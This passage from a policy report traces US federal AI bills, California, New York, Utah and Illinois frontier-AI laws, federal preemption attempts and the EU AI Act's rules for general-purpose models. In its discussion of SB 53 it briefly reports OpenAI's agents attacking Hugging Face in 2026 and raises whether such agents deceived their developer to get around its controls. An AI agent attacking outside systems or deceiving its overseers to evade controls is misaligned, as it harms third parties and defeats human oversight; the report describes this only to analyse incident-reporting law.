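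House members from both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, led by Beyer, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Nathaniel Moran. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write bills and to brief Congress quickly when AI systems malfunction. But a caucus is informal and cannot send a bill to the floor.

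| Proposal | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan rewriting it, 1 December |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Talks stalled without an agreed text, 29 September |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Outline only, 19 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | In committee in both chambers, November |
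| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with members, 5 November |
| Human Control Over AI Act, from Democrat Ro Khanna, to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Planned, 18 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu, to require a means of shutting systems down | Lieu planning to push for it, 18 November |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework only, 28 November |
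| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Approved by congressional negotiators for the final defence bill, 3 December |

### How the FRONTIER Act lost its first six months

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. The House sends a bill to every committee whose subject it touches, and any of those committees' chairs can delay it. The draft also dealt with research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job training, so it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

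The sponsors divided the draft to avoid this. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, though none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety rules went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and then wanted to recombine the pieces for a vote in December. Dividing the draft helped its less controversial parts through committee, but meant the duties on AI companies had to advance without them.

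There was a deeper dispute over whether federal law should override state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, while consumer groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected to that clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

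Section 9(b) of the July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, cited the narrower clause when she called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the clause. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also says that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

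On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. That would satisfy many of the bill's critics but take away much of what industry wants from a federal law, which is a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about growth.

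According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. Her rewrite would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. The AI companies do not offer a clear way to resolve the dispute. Anthropic's private draft would override some state laws, but Amodei's essay of 30 November would leave stricter state laws in place in most areas.

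If the House passed the bill, it would face the Senate's 60-vote rule. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026 and needed at least seven votes from the other side, so Cruz had to negotiate with Klobuchar. A bill can fail in the Senate even after passing the House almost unanimously. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill asking state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it despite a 57 to 43 vote in its favour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

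The president could then veto the bill. On 14 September Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took to suggest that he would not sign new rules. Thune told reporters the same day that Congress could add guardrails without harming America's position in the AI race. But a likely veto also hurts a bill's chances in Congress. Few Republicans gain anything by voting for a bill their own president will reject, and leaders have little floor time to give it. When the Senate talks became public in September, the House had only one week of sittings left before the election.

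Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors can introduce it again, but it will have to go back through committee.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress has made faster progress on exports. The AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced AI chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal which country an exported chip ends up in, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add all three to the annual defence bill, and that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed.

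Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A measure included in that bill does not need 60 votes of its own in the Senate, and a president who objects to it has to veto the whole bill. Committee chairs and lobbyists can still get a measure removed before the text is final. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got negotiators to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips.

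Members of both parties have questioned the administration's approval of Nvidia's chip sales to China.

Industry's position evidently does not decide whether a bill passes. The chip bills are close to passing after years of opposition from the company they affect most, while the safety bills have stalled despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip bills avoid the argument over state laws, since states do not control exports, and supporters can present them as national defence. Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls, which look likely to become law before any of the safety rules he asked for.

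### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat supports a bill, it will need the votes of

60 − 56 = 4

Democrats can pass a safety bill in the House on their own, but they need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. The bill would then need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

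Voters gave them a reason to try. More than half said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring cite 56% from an unnamed exit poll, probably the same one. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for other reasons. Voters also approved restrictions on data centres in local ballots, more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's count and about 33 of 45 by Landes's. Landes found that the main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

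An Annenberg survey from earlier in the year is better evidence of demand for AI rules. It found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congress could not tell from the survey whether those respondents wanted audits, a licence or a ban.

The new majority is divided. A bill close to the Sanders–Casar ban would struggle to attract four Republican senators, while one mild enough for Trump to sign might lose Democrats on the left. Committee rivalries will also continue. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

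Democratic chairs will be able to investigate without a new law, because a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses without 60 votes or the president's consent. Hawley began an inquiry into OpenAI in September with 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, LaCasse reports. Democrats have promised to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, as well as Nvidia and the administration's chip exports. A committee could use hearings to establish what happened in July, but could not order a company to change how it trains a model.

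## State laws and the federal attempt to stop them

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, while Congress has passed none. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the argument over that bill shaped all three later laws.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He told startup founders that he had no confidence that the federal government would act, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). His bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

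The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both chambers passed, would require developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before using the model for anything except training and evaluation, they would have to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", defined as mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a crime the model committed with little human oversight. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not release the model or put it to work internally. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

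A company could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could collect these penalties only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, but could ask a court to order the company to stop before either happened.

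Under this approach, the developer would judge the risk itself, and a court might later find that it had not taken reasonable care. The licence that Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 would instead have required an official to approve a model in advance.

### What the companies wrote

Meta objected mainly to the bill's effect on open-weight models such as its own Llama. A developer cannot control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it, and Meta feared being held liable for their uses. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. But Meta's main worry remained, because the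 developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm.

Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, CalMatters reports. An official analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did, though members of a trade group do not always share its positions.

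OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose SB 1047. It argued that biological and nuclear weapons were matters for federal agencies with the relevant expertise, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. It thought states should deal with subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. OpenAI listed federal bills that it supported instead, including the Senate bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. That bill would not have imposed any of SB 1047's duties on developers.

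Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, broke with the rest of the industry on 26 August by saying that California should probably pass the bill. He called the decision "a tough call" but cited the risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). Among AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it.

### How Anthropic changed the bill

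Anthropic had the most visible effect on the text of SB 1047. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood and listed the changes that would win its support. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would have let the state sue a company for large sums over an inadequate safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that officials could not know which precautions worked when developers were still finding out. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and the first product launch under it had exposed many ambiguities.

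Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would write and publish its own safety protocol and be honest about following it. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted AI developers, which can train a model to refuse, with laptop manufacturers, which cannot prevent a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack. The proposal has the usual weakness of liability, which is that it applies only after the damage is done.

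Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the groups sponsoring it, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Many of them match Anthropic's requests. The table compares those requests with SB 1047 as it passed and with SB 53, which California adopted a year later.

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
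| Content of the safety plan | Left to the company | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Left to the company |
| Penalties before any harm | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent danger | Only for imminent danger, though courts could issue orders | For breaking the duties to publish, report, be truthful and follow the plan |
| State body | Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Division abolished; a nine-member board and an existing agency take over some of its work | No new regulator; the emergency services office receives reports |
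| Plan's quality as evidence in a lawsuit | Add | Added | No such rule |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Contractors in whistleblower rules | Remove | Kept, with lighter duties | Removed |

Wiener also dropped criminal penalties for perjury and a rule on uniform prices for computing power, both of which Anthropic had asked him to remove. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credited the company in its headline, but others had wanted some of the same changes. More than 130 startup founders had signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, a claim Wiener disputed. Calvin attributes the removal of the pricing rule to startups as well as larger companies.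 Anthropic's letter best explains the new liability clause, which was the centre of the company's proposal.

On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Amodei agreed with OpenAI that national security was in theory a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He also expected stricter, more prescriptive rules to make sense in perhaps two or three years, as they do in the aerospace industry. In June 2026, a little under two years later, he proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

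### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), and the Senate agreed by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where a system was used, so that a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI capabilities were developing.

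He did not accept OpenAI's argument that states should stay out. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the companies' warnings about driving business away may have influenced him more than the message suggests.

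His first objection, that the compute threshold missed dangerous small models, does not explain the law he signed in 2025 very well. That law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue and left changes to the Legislature. SB 1047 would have met part of his concern by requiring a state agency to update the threshold every year from 2027. His request for evidence had more influence. He appointed a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, and it published its final report in June 2025.

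### SB 53

Wiener based SB 53 on the working group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Smaller developers must publish a basic report on each model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they report dangers.

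SB 53 requires a company to explain how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be and does not ban the release of a dangerous one, so a company can choose a weak method as long as it describes that method honestly and follows it.

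The bill lost several stronger provisions on its way through the Legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that penalty is

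$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

of a year's revenue.

In one of these late changes, legislators narrowed several types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. SB 53 therefore probably required OpenAI to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 set a lower bar, counting any case in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

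SB 53 does cover models that a company has not released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The public cannot see these summaries. The office must give lawmakers an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, and it may pass on the incident reports themselves.

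Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It preferred a federal law but said powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic). OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had met European or federal standards. The law partly does this by letting the emergency services office accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed that route to common rules, and Meta called the law a positive step. Several trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, had opposed the bill or asked for amendments.

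SB 53 required little change from the companies, because the largest already published safety frameworks. Wiener's office presented this as a benefit, saying the law "codifies these voluntary commitments" and applies them to every large developer (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). A company can now face a penalty for abandoning its framework, whereas breaking the promises it made to the White House in 2023 carried no penalty.

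### New York, Utah and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the result, while asking for a federal law.

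New York's law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. California had given up both provisions, but New York kept them. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, sponsored Utah's HB 286. The bill used SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Developers would also have had to publish a child protection plan if they ran chatbots that had a million monthly users and that children might use.

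The bill cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia withdrew it himself and plans to bring it back in 2027, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). In June he still beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to the bill.

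In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, through SB 315. California's SB 1047 would have required such audits from 2026, and the state's legislators removed the requirement from SB 53. Under the California and New York laws, outsiders mostly have to rely on what a company says about itself.

Lawmakers writing an audit law must also decide who can be an auditor and what auditors should measure. Keith reports that, according to Fiefia, Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that lawmakers must first define the standards auditors would apply.

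California took up both problems in September 2026 with AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 deals with auditors. A 2025 version, as described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required them to enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and disclose their methods. That version applied only to audits required by another state law, and SB 53 requires none. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to set standards and certify models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This would give companies a reason to seek certification, but it could also protect a developer whose certifier was too lenient.

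### Why states could act

Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws. A sponsor there could pass a bill without the other party, whereas senators in Washington needed 60 votes and had to negotiate across party lines. The size of the Democratic majorities mattered as much as the voting procedure. California's SB 1047 won the votes of 61% of the full Assembly and 72.5% of the full state Senate, so it would have passed both chambers even if the state had required 60%.

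State legislators also avoided the dispute that has most delayed the FRONTIER Act, over whether federal law should override state laws. California was able to override its cities' rules on frontier models in SB 53 with little opposition. Each state can also act without waiting for the others. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but with so many attempts, some are likely to succeed.

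A governor can still stop or weaken a bill. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed a California law by a year, and Hochul threatened a veto to get the RAISE Act rewritten. Overriding Newsom would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, including 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 49. In Utah, Republican control of the state government did not help Fiefia, because it gave a Republican White House influence over the legislators he needed.

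### The moratorium and the executive order

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI laws before most of them had passed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill. This kind of bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband funding. States that regulated AI would risk losing that money.

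Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin was larger than the actual opposition because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill but failed.

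Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered "onerous". States with such laws would lose access to any money from a federal broadband programme left over after they had paid for new connections. Trump also requested a proposal to Congress, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

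An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The order suggests arguing that state laws unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states produced nearly all the pork it affected. A First Amendment challenge may be stronger, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish statements about their own products. xAI used that argument in December 2025 against a California law that makes developers describe their training data.

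In April 2026 the Justice Department joined another xAI lawsuit, this one against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The law does not deal with catastrophic risk, so the case will not settle whether states can regulate frontier safety.

The order has not deterred Democratic governors. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following summer. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. The Utah letter had more effect than the order, but it went to a legislature that the president's party controlled. Not all Republican state lawmakers have accepted the White House's position. Fiefia was one of 203 legislators from 42 states who wrote to oppose the three-year override of state laws in the House's June draft. On 1 December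 he said he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

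## How the European Union fitted general-purpose models into a law already in draft

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the European Union already had a bill it could amend. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, were still revising it. Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on the developers of models like ChatGPT's, and the two institutions agreed on a final version in December 2023. But the duties did not apply until August 2025, and the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

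### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal treated AI much as EU law treats machinery or toys. It sorted systems by what people used them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. For chatbots, the main requirement was that users be told they were talking to a machine.

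A large language model fitted badly into this scheme because it has no single use. A small company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would carry the high-risk duties, although only the model's developer knew how the model had been trained. The Council tried to fix this in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. A general-purpose system that could be put to a high-risk use would have to meet high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. A developer could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. Officials had been working on the text for months, so it was not a response to ChatGPT, which was released six days before ministers adopted it.

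### What OpenAI asked for

In September 2022, before most of the public had heard of OpenAI, the company sent Commission and Council officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, even though customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also thought a label would be enough for text or images that people might mistake for human work, and opposed draft wording that would have classed systems producing them as high-risk.

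*Time* magazine obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and revealed it on 20 June 2023, five weeks after Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The two positions can be reconciled, because Altman wanted licences for models above some level of capability, while the wording OpenAI opposed would have covered weak models too. But the paper shows that a company asking for regulation in general may work to narrow a particular rule. *Time* noted that Parliament's text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI got what it wanted on that point, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, so its paper may not have been decisive.

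Altman also tried public pressure. In London on 24 May 2023, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, accused him of attempted blackmail. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". Three weeks after his London remark, Parliament adopted the duties he had complained about.

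### Parliament's duties and the three governments' paper

Parliament approved its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It contained the rules for foundation models that twelve members had promised in their reply to the pause letter. Before selling a foundation model, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. It would also have to document the model, register it in an EU database and, if the model generated content, summarise the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would apply to every foundation model, including small and open-source ones.

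More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, responded that the text would damage European competitiveness. In October, negotiators from Parliament and the Council moved towards a system of tiers, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy then rejected any binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper in November 2023, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications, not the underlying technology.

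France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law. An EU law of this kind fails if at least four governments, representing more than 35% of the EU's population, refuse to support it, and these three represent about 47%.

Two young companies were behind much of this resistance. Mistral was founded in Paris in April 2023, and Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products and not models, as did the three governments. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, announced more than $500 million in funding that November from backers including Bosch and SAP, and also lobbied against rules for foundation models. Paris and Berlin hoped these companies would become European rivals to OpenAI. The governments might have taken the same position for reasons of industrial policy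 without any lobbying, but the companies gave them a specific argument and businesses to protect. In February 2024, after the Act's text was settled, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that the case for protecting an independent European champion had helped Microsoft.

### The December compromise

Parliament refused to give up binding rules. All sides wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024, and they reached one on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. The final Act sets two levels of duties.

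The Act calls a model that can be used for many tasks a "general-purpose AI model". Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". Developers of any model that poses systemic risk must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

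The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

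When negotiators chose the threshold, the Commission said it would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No European company was known to have a model that large, so at first the costly duties applied only to American companies.

| Text | Models covered | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None as such | None on models; duties depend on the use | For breaches by those who make or use a regulated system |
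| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses | High-risk requirements, adapted later | Fines |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Reduce risks, involve independent experts, document and register | Fines |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation models | Publish model cards under a code of conduct | None at first |
| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose models, with more duties for systemic risk | Documents and copyright for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security at the upper level | Fines from August 2026 |

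The drafts suggest that companies had a limited effect. Between June and December, the text dropped the duty to reduce risks for most developers and Parliament's version of the registration requirement for all of them. The three governments also won a larger role for codes, which developers can follow to show compliance, but they did not win self-regulation, because the duties also bind companies that reject the code.

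The compromise also focused the law more closely on the dangers described in the extinction statement. Parliament's list of risks had been broad, whereas the final preamble names biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. These passages explain the law's duties without creating any, but they give the Commission grounds to ask about recursive self-improvement.

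Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began a year later. Providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk without explaining how. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to provide that explanation, in consultation with companies, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only developers of the most advanced models need the third.

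The safety chapter requires a company to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The company must state in advance how much risk it will accept, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risk stays within that limit. On paper, this is the closest the EU has come to setting a condition for pausing. But each company proposes its own limit, so one with a generous limit could continue where a more cautious company would stop. The chapter also calls for independent external evaluators in most cases and sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents.

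OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must show the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises models, that it complies with the Act in some other way.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, remarked that Europe had already legislated much of what Amodei requested that September. This is true of outside testing, at least for companies that follow the Code. But an external evaluator who tests a finished model sees less than the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, who would work inside the company. The Act also does not offer the relief from competition law he wanted, and it sets no limit on the pace of development.

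### Requests to delay the law

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the delay to cover both the high-risk duties and those on general-purpose models, and complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped with others. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that there would be no pause.

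Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying some of the law's duties. Technical standards for high-risk systems were behind schedule, and companies could not easily comply without them. The proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. According to The National Law Review, it moved the duties on systems used in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

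The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The industry thus got much of what it wanted for the uses that the Commission had set out to regulate in 2021, while the rules that negotiators added after ChatGPT kept to their timetable. The Commission had also abandoned a separate proposal, in February 2025, that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, now call that a gap in the law, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

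### The first use of the Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers, test their models and order them to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. The percentage produces the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. At €20 billion, the maximum would be

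0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

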